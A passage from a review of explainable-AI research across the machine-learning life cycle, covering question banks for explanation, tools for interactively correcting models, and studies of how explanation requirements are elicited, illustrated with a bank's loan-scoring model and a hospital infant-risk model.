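The studies also can't separate the effect of the stage from that of the audience. Developers dominate the early stages and clients appear later, so explanations may differ after deployment only because different people are asking for them. To isolate the stage, researchers would have to give the same person the same task at two stages. The stage may still matter, if only because the available data differs. During evaluation, the loan developer knows who repaid, so she can compare error rates across groups. When she monitors new loans, she may have to wait months or years for those outcomes, and until then she can only look for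 changes in the applications and scores.

### Holistic Explainable AI

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, by Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, proposes a much more detailed assignment, called Holistic Explainable AI. The paper criticises data scientists for developing explanation methods for themselves, and aims to explain the whole analysis instead of only the model's outputs. The proposal has six components, five of which correspond to parts of the analysis. The sixth, a communication channel, is a language-model agent that would combine information from the other five and adapt it to the user.

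The framework ranks three groups of users by their expertise in machine learning. Data scientists build and improve models. Data analysts understand machine learning well enough to justify the results to others. Domain experts know their own field but little about machine learning. The loan officer is a domain expert, and the auditor might count as a data analyst. The applicant fits none of the groups, because the framework covers only people who work with the model or use it to make decisions.

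The paper's appendix lists 112 questions, each with suggested methods and the groups that would benefit. The table shows how many questions are marked for each group. A question marked "All" counts toward all three.

| Component | Example for the loan model | Questions | Data scientists | Data analysts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Do the past loans under-represent any group? | 21 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
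| Analysis set-up | What counts as success? | 11 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Learning process | Which settings mattered most in training? | 19 | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Model output | Which inputs lowered this applicant's score? | 17 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Model quality | Is the model less accurate for some groups? | 17 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| Communication channel | How should the developer handle wrong labels? | 27 | 27 | 13 | 1 |
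| Total | | 112 | 102 | 59 | 24 |

Data scientists appear in 102 questions and domain experts in 24, so the question bank has much the same bias that Paterakis and colleagues criticise. Domain experts tend to ask broad questions, such as whether the data are reliable, which current methods struggle to answer. As a partial remedy, at least for questions about data, Paterakis and colleagues suggest that a language-model agent could in future answer a broad question by combining the answers to more specific ones. But they describe the agent without building it, so nobody yet knows whether a loan officer would get a useful answer this way.

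There is also a gap at the end of the life cycle. None of the 112 questions asks whether new records differ from the training data or whether the model's performance has declined since deployment, although the paper says it embeds explanation in every stage of the workflow and its diagram includes deployment and monitoring. Both problems are among those that practitioners in the interview studies most wanted help with.

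An experiment by Zöller and colleagues, which the paper cites, gives some support to one of its assignments. In the experiment, 36 people with varied expertise used a system for automated machine learning. Explanations of the learning process helped only the machine-learning experts understand it, which fits the zero in the table. Domain experts prioritized a global surrogate, and the question bank assigns surrogates to them. This second result is weaker evidence of benefit because it shows only a preference.

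### Assignments that conflict

Paterakis and colleagues assign users in three places: an overview of the framework, a set of more detailed tables, and the question bank. The assignments sometimes differ.

| Function or method | Overview | Detailed tables | Question bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data visualisation | Everyone | Data analysts and data scientists | Data analysts and data scientists |
| Error analysis | Data analysts and data scientists | Everyone | Data scientists, with data analysts on one of four questions |
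| Anchors (rules that guarantee a result) | Domain experts and data analysts, as a local method | Everyone, as an example-based method | Domain experts and data analysts, as a local method |

Of the seventeen functions that appear in both the overview and the detailed tables, ten have different users in the two places. Half of these differences may be harmless. The overview illustrates each function with one sample question, which may interest fewer people than the function as a whole. This could explain why the overview lists fewer users for error analysis and for the three kinds of post-hoc explanation, but not why it lists more users for five other functions. For example, if everyone benefits from the sample question about data visualisation, the detailed tables shouldn't limit that function to analysts and data scientists.

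The conflict over who should use error analysis would affect the bank's loan officer. According to the paper's text, domain experts can use error analysis to find cases where they shouldn't rely on the model, and a loan officer needs to know which cases those are. A designer who read only the overview or the question bank wouldn't offer error analysis to the officer.

The entries that say "All" do not match a method to any particular user, and they are most common where a designer would most want guidance. The detailed table for model output assigns all three kinds of post-hoc explanation, which include SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, to everyone. The question bank is more specific. It assigns LIME and SHAP to domain experts alone for the question of which inputs influenced a single prediction. Yet in Bhatt and colleagues' list of deployed explanations, three of the six feature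 attributions went to engineers.

The paper acknowledges that no user study or survey has yet validated the approach. Its assignments are therefore proposals, and a designer would first have to decide which version to test.

### How existing tools scored

Paterakis and colleagues also used the question bank to look for gaps in existing software. They scored 23 tools, 14 for explanation and 9 for automated machine learning, which chooses and tunes models with little human help. They gave each tool a tick or a cross for every question. A summary chart shows the percentage of questions answered in each component, using the best tool from each category. This method is generous, since no single tool achieves all of those scores, but coverage was still low.

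The results for analysis set-up reveal a real gap. None of the 14 explanation tools answered any of the 11 questions, though the paper points out that they were not designed for this. The best scores were 7 out of 11, for JADBio and Amazon SageMaker Autopilot, both commercial systems for automated machine learning. No tool at all answered four of the questions:

- What output can the user expect from the model?
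- How does the validation procedure work, shown visually?
- Does the measure of performance fit the business goals?
- What counts as success?

The question bank assigns three of these to domain experts alone and the fourth to everyone. The four also resemble what the clients in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews wanted to discuss before a project went ahead.

The result for the communication channel is less informative. None of the 23 tools answered any of its 27 questions, which make up almost a quarter of the bank. But the researchers wrote these questions for a new kind of tool, the proposed agent, which would do things like diagnose a fault and recommend a remedy. Existing tools were bound to do badly on them.

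George Paterakis, the lead author, works for the company behind JADBio, which tied for the best score on set-up. The paper declares no competing interests. His affiliation doesn't prove the scoring was biased, but an independent team should repeat the scoring before a bank relies on it to choose software. A tick means only that the tool can answer the question, not that anyone in the intended group understood the answer.

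### Phases of building the explanation

*XAIR* (2023), a review of reviews, organises the literature on explanation by the five phases of the software development life cycle (requirements, design, implementation, evaluation and deployment). Its search covered 2018 to 2022 and returned 1,327 results, of which 227 reviews remained after screening for topic and quality. About 44% of these reviews concerned the design of explanation methods, about 15% particular use cases, only about 6% requirements, and about 5% how people interact with explanations.

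These phases cover building an explanation tool, whereas CRISP-ML(Q) covers building the model that the tool explains. The same word can therefore refer to different work. For Decker and colleagues, "evaluation" means testing the loan model, perhaps with SHAP, while in *XAIR* it means testing whether SHAP's explanations are good. The two cycles can also run at different times. A bank might decide what its applicants need to know, and design the explanation, years after deploying the model.

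In the software cycle, requirements come before the choice of any explanation method, whatever stage the model has reached. A designer who confused this cycle with the model's life cycle might conclude that requirements matter only at the start of the model's life. The small share of reviews on requirements suggests that researchers have paid this step little attention, although the percentages count reviews rather than original studies.

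### One record for the whole life of a model

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, proposes that developers keep one record of a model's behaviour and query it whenever somebody needs an explanation during the life cycle. The usual practice of running a new explanation method for each question repeats work and can produce conflicting accounts of the same model.

One example is a model that predicts whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, is old enough to harvest. During development, developers ask which measurements matter and where the model fails. After deployment, farm workers ask why the model considers a batch unready and what would change that. Auditors check over time whether the model treats different abalone populations consistently, and wholesalers want a justification of the price.

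The proposal borrows from constructive empiricism, a view of science developed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. On this view, a theory must agree with everything that scientists have observed, but they need not believe what it says about things nobody can observe. Müller and colleagues apply this to models through three obligations:

1. The record must be empirically adequate. It contains a readable surrogate, such as a set of rules, that gives the same output as the model for every input observed so far.
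2. It must be adaptable. If a new observation contradicts the surrogate, a procedure settled in advance revises the surrogate until they agree again.
3. It must be auditable. The developers document their assumptions, their choices and how the record is updated, so that outsiders can check it.

The first obligation is stricter than usual, since developers normally accept a surrogate that sometimes disagrees with the model, but it offers no guarantee about untried inputs. The researchers demonstrated the idea with CoBoT, an algorithm that builds and revises a set of rules for a neural network as observations arrive.

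For the loan model, the developer could use the record to find which inputs appear in the most rules. The officer could see the rule that covers the current applicant, and the auditor could compare the rules that apply to different groups. The applicant could get the nearest rule that leads to approval. However, that rule might cover a combination of income and debts that the bank has never run through the model, so the surrogate could be wrong about it. The bank would need to run the model on the altered application before advising the applicant, and then add the result to the record.

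A shared record would make the four explanations consistent with each other, but it would not determine which one each person should get. Somebody would still have to design the query and the display for the officer and the applicant. The surrogate may also become harder to read over time, because matching more observations may take more rules. The proposal uses compactness only to choose among surrogates that already match every observation.

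The proposal also assumes that the model never changes. Once a bank retrains its model, the old observations describe a model no longer in use, so the bank would have to start a new record or at least run the old applications through the new model. It would still have a reason to keep the old record. Tomsett and colleagues argue that an auditor who examines a past refusal should get the same explanation as on the day of the decision, and for that the bank needs a record of the model it used then.

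## Interactive tools for refining a model step by step

Interactive refinement tools let people change a model when an explanation reveals a fault, whereas most of the explanation tools described so far leave the model as it is. Schwalbe and Finzel call a system correctable if a person can adapt it in a targeted way to make its decisions correct, either by relabelling data or by constraining how the model learns. People repeat this process until the model is good enough.

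| Step | What happens to the loan model | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Someone looks at a score and the reasons for it. | Officer or developer |
| Diagnose | Someone decides whether the reasons are wrong, and why. | Officer for mistakes about lending, developer for mistakes in data or code |
| Correct | Someone changes a label, a record or the influence of an input. | Developer, or officer if the controls suit her |
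| Retrain | A program fits the model again with the correction included. | Developer, or the tool automatically |
| Check | Someone compares the new scores, reasons and error rates with the old ones. | Developer for error rates, officer for reasons |

The applicant can report that a missed payment in his record is a clerical error, but he has no access to the rest of the loop. The officer now needs explanations for two tasks, deciding on applications and helping to repair the model. An explanation that suits the first task may not suit the second.

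### Software for inspection and diagnosis

*explAIner* (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) divides the loop into understanding, diagnosis and refinement. The software is an add-on to TensorBoard, a dashboard that developers use to monitor neural networks. During understanding, the user explores a diagram of the network and reads short descriptions of its parts. During diagnosis, the user runs LIME or another explanation method on a chosen record, or looks at how the numbers in one part of the network changed during training.

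Refinement changes the model's state, meaning the values of its weights and other parameters. The software implements this phase as written recommendations, which it generates by applying rules of thumb to the network's design, its apparent task and the earlier findings. In one example, when a network misread a handwritten 7, the software recommended convolutional layers, which process an image in small patches. After that change, the explanations highlighted the relevant parts of the digit.

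Spinner and colleagues expect novices to learn by alternating between understanding and diagnosis. Model users mostly diagnose and write reports to justify their choices. Developers alternate between diagnosis and refinement. The framework does not separately consider consumers of AI products, such as the loan applicant.

Two novices, two model users and five developers each tried the software for about an hour with a researcher alongside. Most agreed that the three phases made sense, though many would have merged the first two. Developers valued diagnosis more than the other participants did. Distrust of the explanations themselves was common, but less so among the model users. Participants disagreed about refinement because some doubted that software could recommend changes competently. About half thought the system was too complex for beginners.

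The sessions collected opinions and did not measure whether anyone built a better model. They included two novices and two model users, too few to establish that the groups need different phases.

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes software from Google that works with any model because it needs only the inputs and outputs. The user edits a record and runs the model again. Two of the paper's example questions are whether a woman would have got a loan if she were a man, and how much a small rise in income would change the result. The tool also finds the most similar existing record in the data that received the other outcome, whereas DiCE and similar methods construct an altered record.

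The two functions can seem to contradict each other. In one demonstration, a neural network predicted whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. For one person, raising capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 increased the predicted probability from 0.336 to 0.991. Yet the most similar person whom the network put in the high-income group had no capital gains. A plot over the whole range of capital gains showed that the network associated small gains with a low income, large gains with a high one, and zero gains with neither. Someone who tried only the edit might have concluded that higher gains always raise the predicted probability.

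The tool helped two technology workers find bugs. One saw a flat plot for an input he expected to matter and traced it to code that kept the input from reaching the deployed model. The other compared two versions of a health model and found that the code for one had swapped the first and last measurements. The error figures had looked reasonable because the same code prepared the training and test data. A doctor might have noticed the odd predictions, but only someone who could read the code could have fixed them. Wexler and colleagues report these cases as successes but had no comparison group that used other tools.

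The tool's designers originally hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil-society groups as well. After testing, they narrowed the audience to people with some machine-learning experience, because users must supply a trained model and a dataset, which a rejected applicant, for example, does not have.

Wexler and colleagues also removed some interactivity. On the page for comparing groups, users can move the threshold that separates approval from refusal. At first, each movement immediately rearranged a display of all the records. Users found the constant changes and the delay confusing, so the team replaced that display with tables of correct and incorrect predictions and curves of the error rates at every threshold. Users were much more satisfied with the simpler page. It also suits the task better, since someone choosing a threshold needs to know how many errors the model makes for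 each group rather than where each record has moved.

Within the What-If Tool, users can mainly correct thresholds. To fix other faults, they have to change the data or the code and retrain the model.

### How a correction reaches the model

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, let users correct a model by editing its explanation. Their program, EluciDebug, sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. It uses naive Bayes, which combines the size of each folder with the probability of each word in it. Users see a bar for each word and can drag it up or down, and they can also add or remove words. The bar controls p in the formula

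Pr(w | c) = (p_wc + F_wc) / (Σ p_xc + Σ F_xc)

Pr(w | c) is the probability of word w in folder c, and F_wc is the number of times the word occurs in that folder's training messages. The sums run over every word x that the classifier uses. The term p_wc adds imaginary occurrences, normally one per word, so that no probability is zero.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words that occur 40 times in total in the hockey messages, and four of those occurrences are "stanley". With p at 1 for every word, the probability of "stanley" is (1 + 4) / (10 + 40) = 0.10. If the user drags the bar for "stanley" until its p is 11, the probability rises to (11 + 4) / (20 + 40) = 0.25, and the word counts more strongly towards hockey. The word counts, F, grow as the user labels more messages, so the program increases p in proportion to preserve the effect of the edit.

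This works because the bars correspond directly to the model's own parameters. The bars in a SHAP chart for the bank's gradient-boosting model do not, so if an officer dragged the bar for debts from −15 to −5, SHAP would not determine how the trees should change.

CAIPI, a method that Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, propose, avoids this problem by turning the correction into new training data:

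1. The program selects a record whose label would be informative, usually one about which the model is uncertain.
2. It displays the prediction and a LIME explanation.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes irrelevant inputs, the person marks those inputs.
4. For each marked input, the program makes c copies of the record, changes that input's value in each copy and keeps the label. Teso and Kersting call these copies counterexamples.
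5. The program adds the record and its copies to the training data and fits the model again.

The copies have the same outcome but different values of the marked input, so the model is less likely to rely on that input. The method works with any model and any local explanation.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, change the training objective instead of the data. A model normally learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. They add a penalty for sensitivity to inputs that a person has marked:

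L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term is the usual loss for wrong predictions. yₙₖ is 1 if record n had outcome k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gave to that outcome.
- The second term is the explanation penalty. A_nd is 1 if the person marked input d as irrelevant for record n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log-probabilities, added together, change when that input, x_nd, changes slightly.
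- The third term discourages large values of the model's parameters, θᵢ.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

The effect is easiest to see in a logistic regression with two outcomes, repayment and default, where the derivative is (1 − 2p)w. Here p is the predicted probability of repayment and w is the weight on the marked input. At p = 0.8, the penalty for one record is 0.36λ₁w², so training tends to shrink w. At p = 0.5, the penalty is zero regardless of w. The penalty is therefore poorly suited to CAIPI's usual way of selecting records, which favours those with p near 0.5. It also requires a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, so it cannot be used with the bank's gradient-boosting model.

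Teso and Kersting compared the two approaches on pictures of clothing. They added a small patch to a corner of every image, and its shade indicated the right answer in the training images but was random in the test images. A neural network without corrections relied on the patch and scored 48% on the test. One counterexample per training image raised the score to 82%. The explanation penalty raised it to 85%, and using more counterexamples raised it above 85%.

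These simulated corrections were always right and covered every training image. Nobody would mark tens of thousands of images by hand, although a developer who already knew about the patches could write a program to do it. The experiment therefore shows that both methods can remove a known fault, but not that people can find the fault or supply enough corrections.

### One correction to the loan model

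Suppose many of the bank's past borrowers with short credit histories were also heavily in debt, and the model has learned to treat a short history itself as a sign of default. The officer and the developer could use CAIPI on past loans, because the bank already knows who repaid them. The officer could not supply the true label for new applications.

The developer and the officer start with a borrower who had large debts and a one-year credit history, and who defaulted. The model gives him a score of 41, correctly below the threshold of 60, but LIME lists his short history as the main reason. The officer knows from the file that his debts caused the default. The developer then checks the other loans and finds that, among borrowers with small debts, those with short histories repaid as often as those with longer ones.

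The officer marks credit history as irrelevant. With c = 3, the program might add copies of the record with histories of 4, 9 and 15 years, all labelled as defaults. The developer retrains the model and compares error rates for borrowers with short and long histories, using loans she held back from training. The officer rechecks the same borrower's explanation to see whether debts now come first.

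Three extra records will hardly affect a model trained on 10,000 loans, so the officer would have to repeat this many times. CAIPI also makes no counterexamples for the borrower who suffers most from the fault, one with small debts and a short history who repaid but whom the model wrongly scored at 50. Because that prediction is wrong, CAIPI only collects the right label. The developer could extend the method to make copies of this borrower's record too. But if credit history turned out to be irrelevant for everyone, it would be simpler to remove the input and retrain.

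### Experiments with people who correct models

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. The program began with ten labelled messages about hockey and baseball, and participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty people saw explanations and could edit the words as well as label messages, while the other 37 saw no explanations and could only label.

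| Result | Explanations and editing | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy (F1) with the limited word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy (F1) when the classifier used every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

F1 combines the share of a folder's messages that the classifier finds with the share of the messages it puts there that belong. With the limited word list, each action by the first group improved F1 about twice as much as each action by the second. But the second group labelled almost four times as many messages, and its classifiers performed better when Kulesza and colleagues later retrained them on every word. Editing the explanation therefore helps most when labels are scarce, as when someone starts a new folder.

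The first group's better understanding is less certain. During the test, only that group had a chart of the important words for the new example. Most of its advantage came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic, which the chart would have helped its members answer. Even with explanations, they averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about how folder size affected predictions. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of seeing explanations from the benefit of editing them, since the same people could do both.

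*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) compared different explanations for people who could all make the same corrections. Seventy health workers tried to improve a model that predicted diabetes from the records of 768 patients. The model's initial accuracy was 80%. The participants could drop inputs, restrict their ranges, or choose data problems for the program to fix automatically, and the program then retrained the model.

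One group saw data-centred explanations, which showed each input's distribution and a rating of the data's quality. A second group saw model-centred explanations, which were a SHAP ranking and a list of decision rules. A third group saw both. The table shows the share of attempts that raised accuracy above its starting value.

| Explanations | Manual changes | Automatic fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centred | 64% | 43% |
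| Model-centred | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 75% | 59% |

The group with both kinds ended with significantly higher accuracy than either other group, though its members reported a heavier workload. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust or understanding.

The evidence that data-centred explanations beat model-centred ones is weaker, because the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that 59.25% of the data-centred group and 40% of the model-centred group improved the model. Those percentages fit groups of 27 and 25 people respectively, but the paper gives the sizes as 25 and 27, so the group labels may be swapped.

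Even the combined version's advantage could be partly due to who stayed in the study. Bhattacharya and colleagues randomly assigned 92 people and excluded 22 who did not finish the tasks or the questions, which left only 18 in the combined group. If the groups started at equal size, more than half of the exclusions came from the combined group, and those who stayed may have been more persistent. Participants could also try many settings and keep the one with the best test result, so some gains may not carry over to new patients.

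In interviews with another 30 health workers, 16 said that model-centred explanations alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. They already had opinions about which inputs mattered for diabetes. But 13 said that details of data problems were important for medical researchers and less relevant to health workers. A nurse may therefore need a plot of the data when repairing the model and something else when treating a patient. Holistic Explainable AI assigns domain experts very few questions about data. That may suit the nurse's daily work, but it would leave her poorly equipped to correct the model.

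In *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023) asked what corrections people would want to make to a model, before there was a tool for making them. Their 20 participants analysed data at work, and half had formal training in machine learning. Each participant saw 50 films sorted into genres, displayed in a table and three charts, and could move, recolour or rewrite the entries. A researcher imitated the model by changing the display by hand.

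Both groups made similar edits, mostly to genres and probabilities. But participants with training wanted performance measures beside the controls, while the others wanted explanations of the model's behaviour. This gives some support to matching tools to users by expertise, although personal preference better predicted whether and how someone made changes. Even the untrained participants built machine-learning solutions for their own work, so people who don't, such as loan officers, might want something different.

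Nearly all participants preferred to make several changes before the model updated. Many also wanted to put a film in two genres, which isn't possible in a model that allows only one label per film. Because the researcher simulated the updates, the study shows which corrections people want to make but not whether those corrections would improve a real model.

### Corrections that make the model worse

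Kulesza and colleagues warn that feedback can make predictions worse, and cite an earlier paper on the same idea, *Explanatory Debugging* (2010) by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues. EluciDebug therefore has an undo button that lets users undo any number of steps. In EXMOS, even in the most successful group, a quarter of the manual attempts failed to raise accuracy.

A correction can make a model less accurate even when the person making it knows the field well. An example is the model that adds holiday spending back to an applicant's bank balance to recover his capacity to repay. A loan officer who sees holiday spending in the explanation might sensibly mark it as irrelevant to repayment. If spending and capacity are independent and have equal variance, the balance and spending together predict capacity perfectly, but the balance alone explains only half of the variance in capacity. Her correction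 would therefore make the model much less accurate.

Fear of such mistakes keeps some people from making corrections. Three of Crisan and colleagues' participants worried about introducing bias, and one of them declined to change anything. Some health workers in the EXMOS interviews wanted a group of colleagues to approve changes first. *Talking Back* (2025), a conceptual paper, discusses a system that instead challenges the user when a new label seems to conflict with an earlier one. If an officer labelled two similar applicants differently, the program would show her both records, and she could change a label or explain which difference mattered. The paper does not test whether this produces better corrections.

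Large numbers of past corrections can also mislead a model. Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops*, used more than a million logged changes to a European Central Bank securities database to predict which records needed correcting. Most of the changes came from a tool for editing many records at once. On the full test data, the model found 67% of the wrong issue dates, and 96% of its warnings about them were right. On corrections from the tool experts use to review individual warnings, it found none of the wrong issue, coupon or maturity dates. A bank that trained a model on its officers' past corrections could have the same problem if officers corrected different kinds of cases in different ways.

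### Lost trust and hidden faults

Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three sessions in which a system learned to classify small images. Each session had the same images and the same five predictions, the last two of which were correct. Without explanations, 35% of the students thought the system had learned the right rule. That share was 65% when the explanations eventually highlighted the right pixels and 12% when they never did. The share who thought the system had learned to classify images correctly also fell, from 65% without explanations to 29% with explanations that never highlighted the right pixels.

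The students only watched, so the experiment does not show whether requests for corrections lower trust. They plausibly might, because CAIPI usually selects records that the model is uncertain about and therefore likely to get wrong. An officer who saw only these records would underestimate the model's accuracy on ordinary applications. The bank could reduce this problem by including some randomly chosen records.

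Explanations can also fail to show the fault that needs correcting. The diabetes data in EXMOS had abnormally many zeros in several inputs. Plots of the data showed these zeros, and one health worker concluded that something was wrong with the system rather than with the patients. The SHAP ranking and the decision rules described what the model had learned from the faulty data, so people who saw only these had little reason to suspect the zeros.

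CAIPI has a related weakness because it relies on post-hoc explanations, which can misrepresent what the model computed. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times for each prediction and kept the inputs it selected most often, which made the explanations more stable but not necessarily more faithful. The officer cannot mark an input that the loan model uses if LIME leaves it out, and she may spend time correcting a fault that does not exist if LIME includes an input that the model ignores.

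## How explanation requirements are elicited

Requirement elicitation means finding out from users and other affected people what a system must do, in this case what it must explain. Developers can ask them before building an explanation, as Crisan and colleagues did with corrections. Without elicitation, the bank's developer has to infer the officer's and the applicant's needs from their roles, as in most matching schemes. The table shows how she could use six common elicitation methods.

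| Method | Use for the loan model | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Ask one officer at a time what she finds unclear about the scores, and follow up on her answers. | Detailed needs and the reasons for them |
| Focus group | Have six officers discuss the scores with a moderator. | Shared needs and disagreements |
| Survey | Send the same questions to every branch. | Answers from many people, with no chance to follow up |
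| Scenario | Describe an imaginary application, show a mock-up of the screen and ask what the officer would do next. | The actions she expects to take, in her own terms |
| Question-driven design | Collect the questions officers would ask about a score, group them and match each group to a method. | A ranked list of questions, with candidate tools |
| Observation with a prototype | Watch officers use an early version on real applications. | Needs that officers show in their work but may not be able to describe |

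### Interviews, focus groups and a survey on the same software

In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) compared the first three methods at a large German IT consulting company. Employees said what they wanted explained in the company's web-based personnel software. The study included two focus groups of six people each and interviews with 18 people. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished it and 188 gave usable answers. Many of those who dropped out did so after the introduction to explainability.

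Obaidi and colleagues also tested when to show people a checklist of possible needs. One focus group and nine interviewees saw the checklist from the start. The other participants, including everyone in the survey, first named needs freely and then used the checklist to look for more. The table gives the results for this second procedure. It counts each distinct need once, however many people mention it, and the hours include the moderator's time.

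| | Focus group | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 9 | 188 |
| Distinct needs | 27 | 133 | 364 |
| Distinct needs per participant | 4.5 | 14.8 | 1.9 |
| Distinct needs per person-hour | 4.5 | 11.5 | 9.3 |

The survey produced the longest list of needs and interviews made the best use of people's time, but the lists hardly overlapped. Of the 133 needs that nine people raised in interviews, 105 came up in neither the survey nor the focus group. One engineer decided which needs were the same, consulting a second when in doubt, and looser matching would have found more overlap. Even so, probably none of the three lists was complete.

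Interviewees who saw the checklist from the start named 11.7 distinct needs on average, while those who saw it later named 14.8. Obaidi and colleagues therefore recommend starting with an open phase, in case an early checklist narrows what people think of. The difference may be due to chance, because each version had only nine interviewees and the researchers ran no significance tests.

The personnel software was not an AI system. Counting needs also ignores how much each one matters, so a remark about a confusing menu counts as much as a question about why the software rejected a request. Obaidi and colleagues also warn about two biases in direct questions. Hypothetical bias is the difference between how people say they would act in an imagined situation and how they act in a real one. The "why-not mentality" is the habit of saying yes to any offered explanation because it seems to have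 no downside, even though explanations can make software harder to use and take effort to read.

### A hospital team that asked first and watched later

Observation, a method Obaidi and colleagues did not test, proved decisive in a Norwegian hospital. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following a development team there whose model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Clinicians usually cannot diagnose the condition confidently until a child is one to two years old, and they rely heavily on intuition that takes years to develop.

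The team, which included two specialists in explanation methods, assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked. It had already tried to explain the model with existing methods, but the results had not satisfied clinicians. The team then asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the model. The clinicians could not say, even when they saw mock-ups, because they had no experience with such a system and were busy with real patients.

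The team considered testing several candidate explanations in a laboratory but could not afford it, so it built an application that showed only the predicted risk, hoping the missing explanation would prompt questions. The clinic's head allowed a trial on up to ten infants, on condition that clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment. Nine infants took part.

For the first infant, the model predicted a 1% risk. The clinicians agreed with a shrug and asked for no explanation. The model also predicted a 1% risk for the second infant, but the clinicians had seen slightly worrying signs and planned another examination. One of them, whom the paper calls Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike".

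This was the first useful hint, but the team still didn't know what such a display should look like. The team spent three days watching the clinicians work and saw three of them disagree about an infant. One found the ten seconds of video that worried her and played them three times, pointing at the screen. By the end the other two saw what she had seen, although nobody had described it in words.

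The developers concluded that clinicians might want to check the model's predictions in the same way. For the third infant, they added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window of the video. The overall predicted risk was 8%, and Hanne wondered why it was not 0 or 1%. The graph rose near the end, so she and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist. This can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually harmless on its own. Hanne said the graph let her compare what she saw in the video with the model's predictions.

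The clinicians used the graph in much the same way for most of the remaining infants. The exception was the eighth infant, whose risk they judged to be low before the model predicted 76%. Hanne first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and did a structured assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to follow the child more closely.

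Sporsem and colleagues call the need that emerged an evaluative requirement, meaning that the system must let users examine its evidence and compare its output with their own assessment. Here, clinicians needed to see which parts of the video had a high predicted risk so that they could replay them. A feature attribution would not necessarily have met this need, and the graph does not show which movements influenced the model's prediction.

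That gap is also a danger, because the model may have reacted to something other than the clenched fist Hanne saw in a part of the video with a higher predicted risk. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may project their own reasoning onto the model and so trust it too much, assuming when it disagrees that they must have overlooked something. Hanne's reaction to the eighth infant is as consistent with this overtrust as with careful checking. The case does not show which it was, because its outcome was the clinicians' trust and not the accuracy of their decisions.

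The case involved three clinicians, nine infants and only one serious disagreement. Two of the paper's authors were also informants, and the hospital, the university and one author may profit if the system reaches the market. These limitations make it less certain that the team found the right explanation, as it believed it had, but they don't undermine the finding that direct questions failed and observation led to a usable design.

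The failed interviews seem to contradict Obaidi and colleagues' finding that interviews were the most efficient method. Sporsem and colleagues note this contradiction and point out that the comparison did not include observation. Another likely reason for the different results is that the interviewees at the consulting company already had the personnel software at work and spent three minutes with it before answering, while the clinicians had to imagine a system unlike any they had used. If this is right, the bank's developer could interview officers about the old scoring rule straight away, but should give them a working prototype before asking about a new kind of model. She should also include applications on which the officers and the model disagree, since the hospital team learned almost nothing from cases of agreement.

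### Needs that have little to do with the algorithm

In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) asked 84 people to name the last three programs they had used, then asked what had frustrated or confused them and what else they would like to know. They avoided asking people whether they wanted explanations, because earlier studies had found that people tend to say yes. Three researchers found 315 needs for explanation in the answers and sorted them into the taxonomy that Obaidi and colleagues later used as a checklist.

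| Category | Share of needs | Similar need at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 50.5% | How does the officer enter a corrected income? |
| System behaviour | 30.2% | Why did the application disappear from her list? |
| Domain knowledge | 8.6% | What does "revolving credit" mean? |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% | Who can see the applicant's bank statements? |
| User interface | 3.5% | Why did the last update move the search box? |

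Questions about an algorithm and its output, which fall under system behaviour, made up only 4.8% of all needs. Most of the programs were messengers, email, office software and the like, so the share would probably be higher for a loan model. Interaction accounted for 75% of the needs in productivity and creative software but 44% in communication software, where privacy and security mattered more.

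The researchers also counted implicit needs, such as a complaint that some functions were not obvious. A clearer menu might solve that problem better than an explanation. Still, the result agrees with what Sipos and colleagues found when art historians asked what a button did, a question missing from the question bank. Someone who elicits needs only with a list of questions about models will miss these problems. Being unable to correct an applicant's income may harm an officer's decision more than never having seen a SHAP value.

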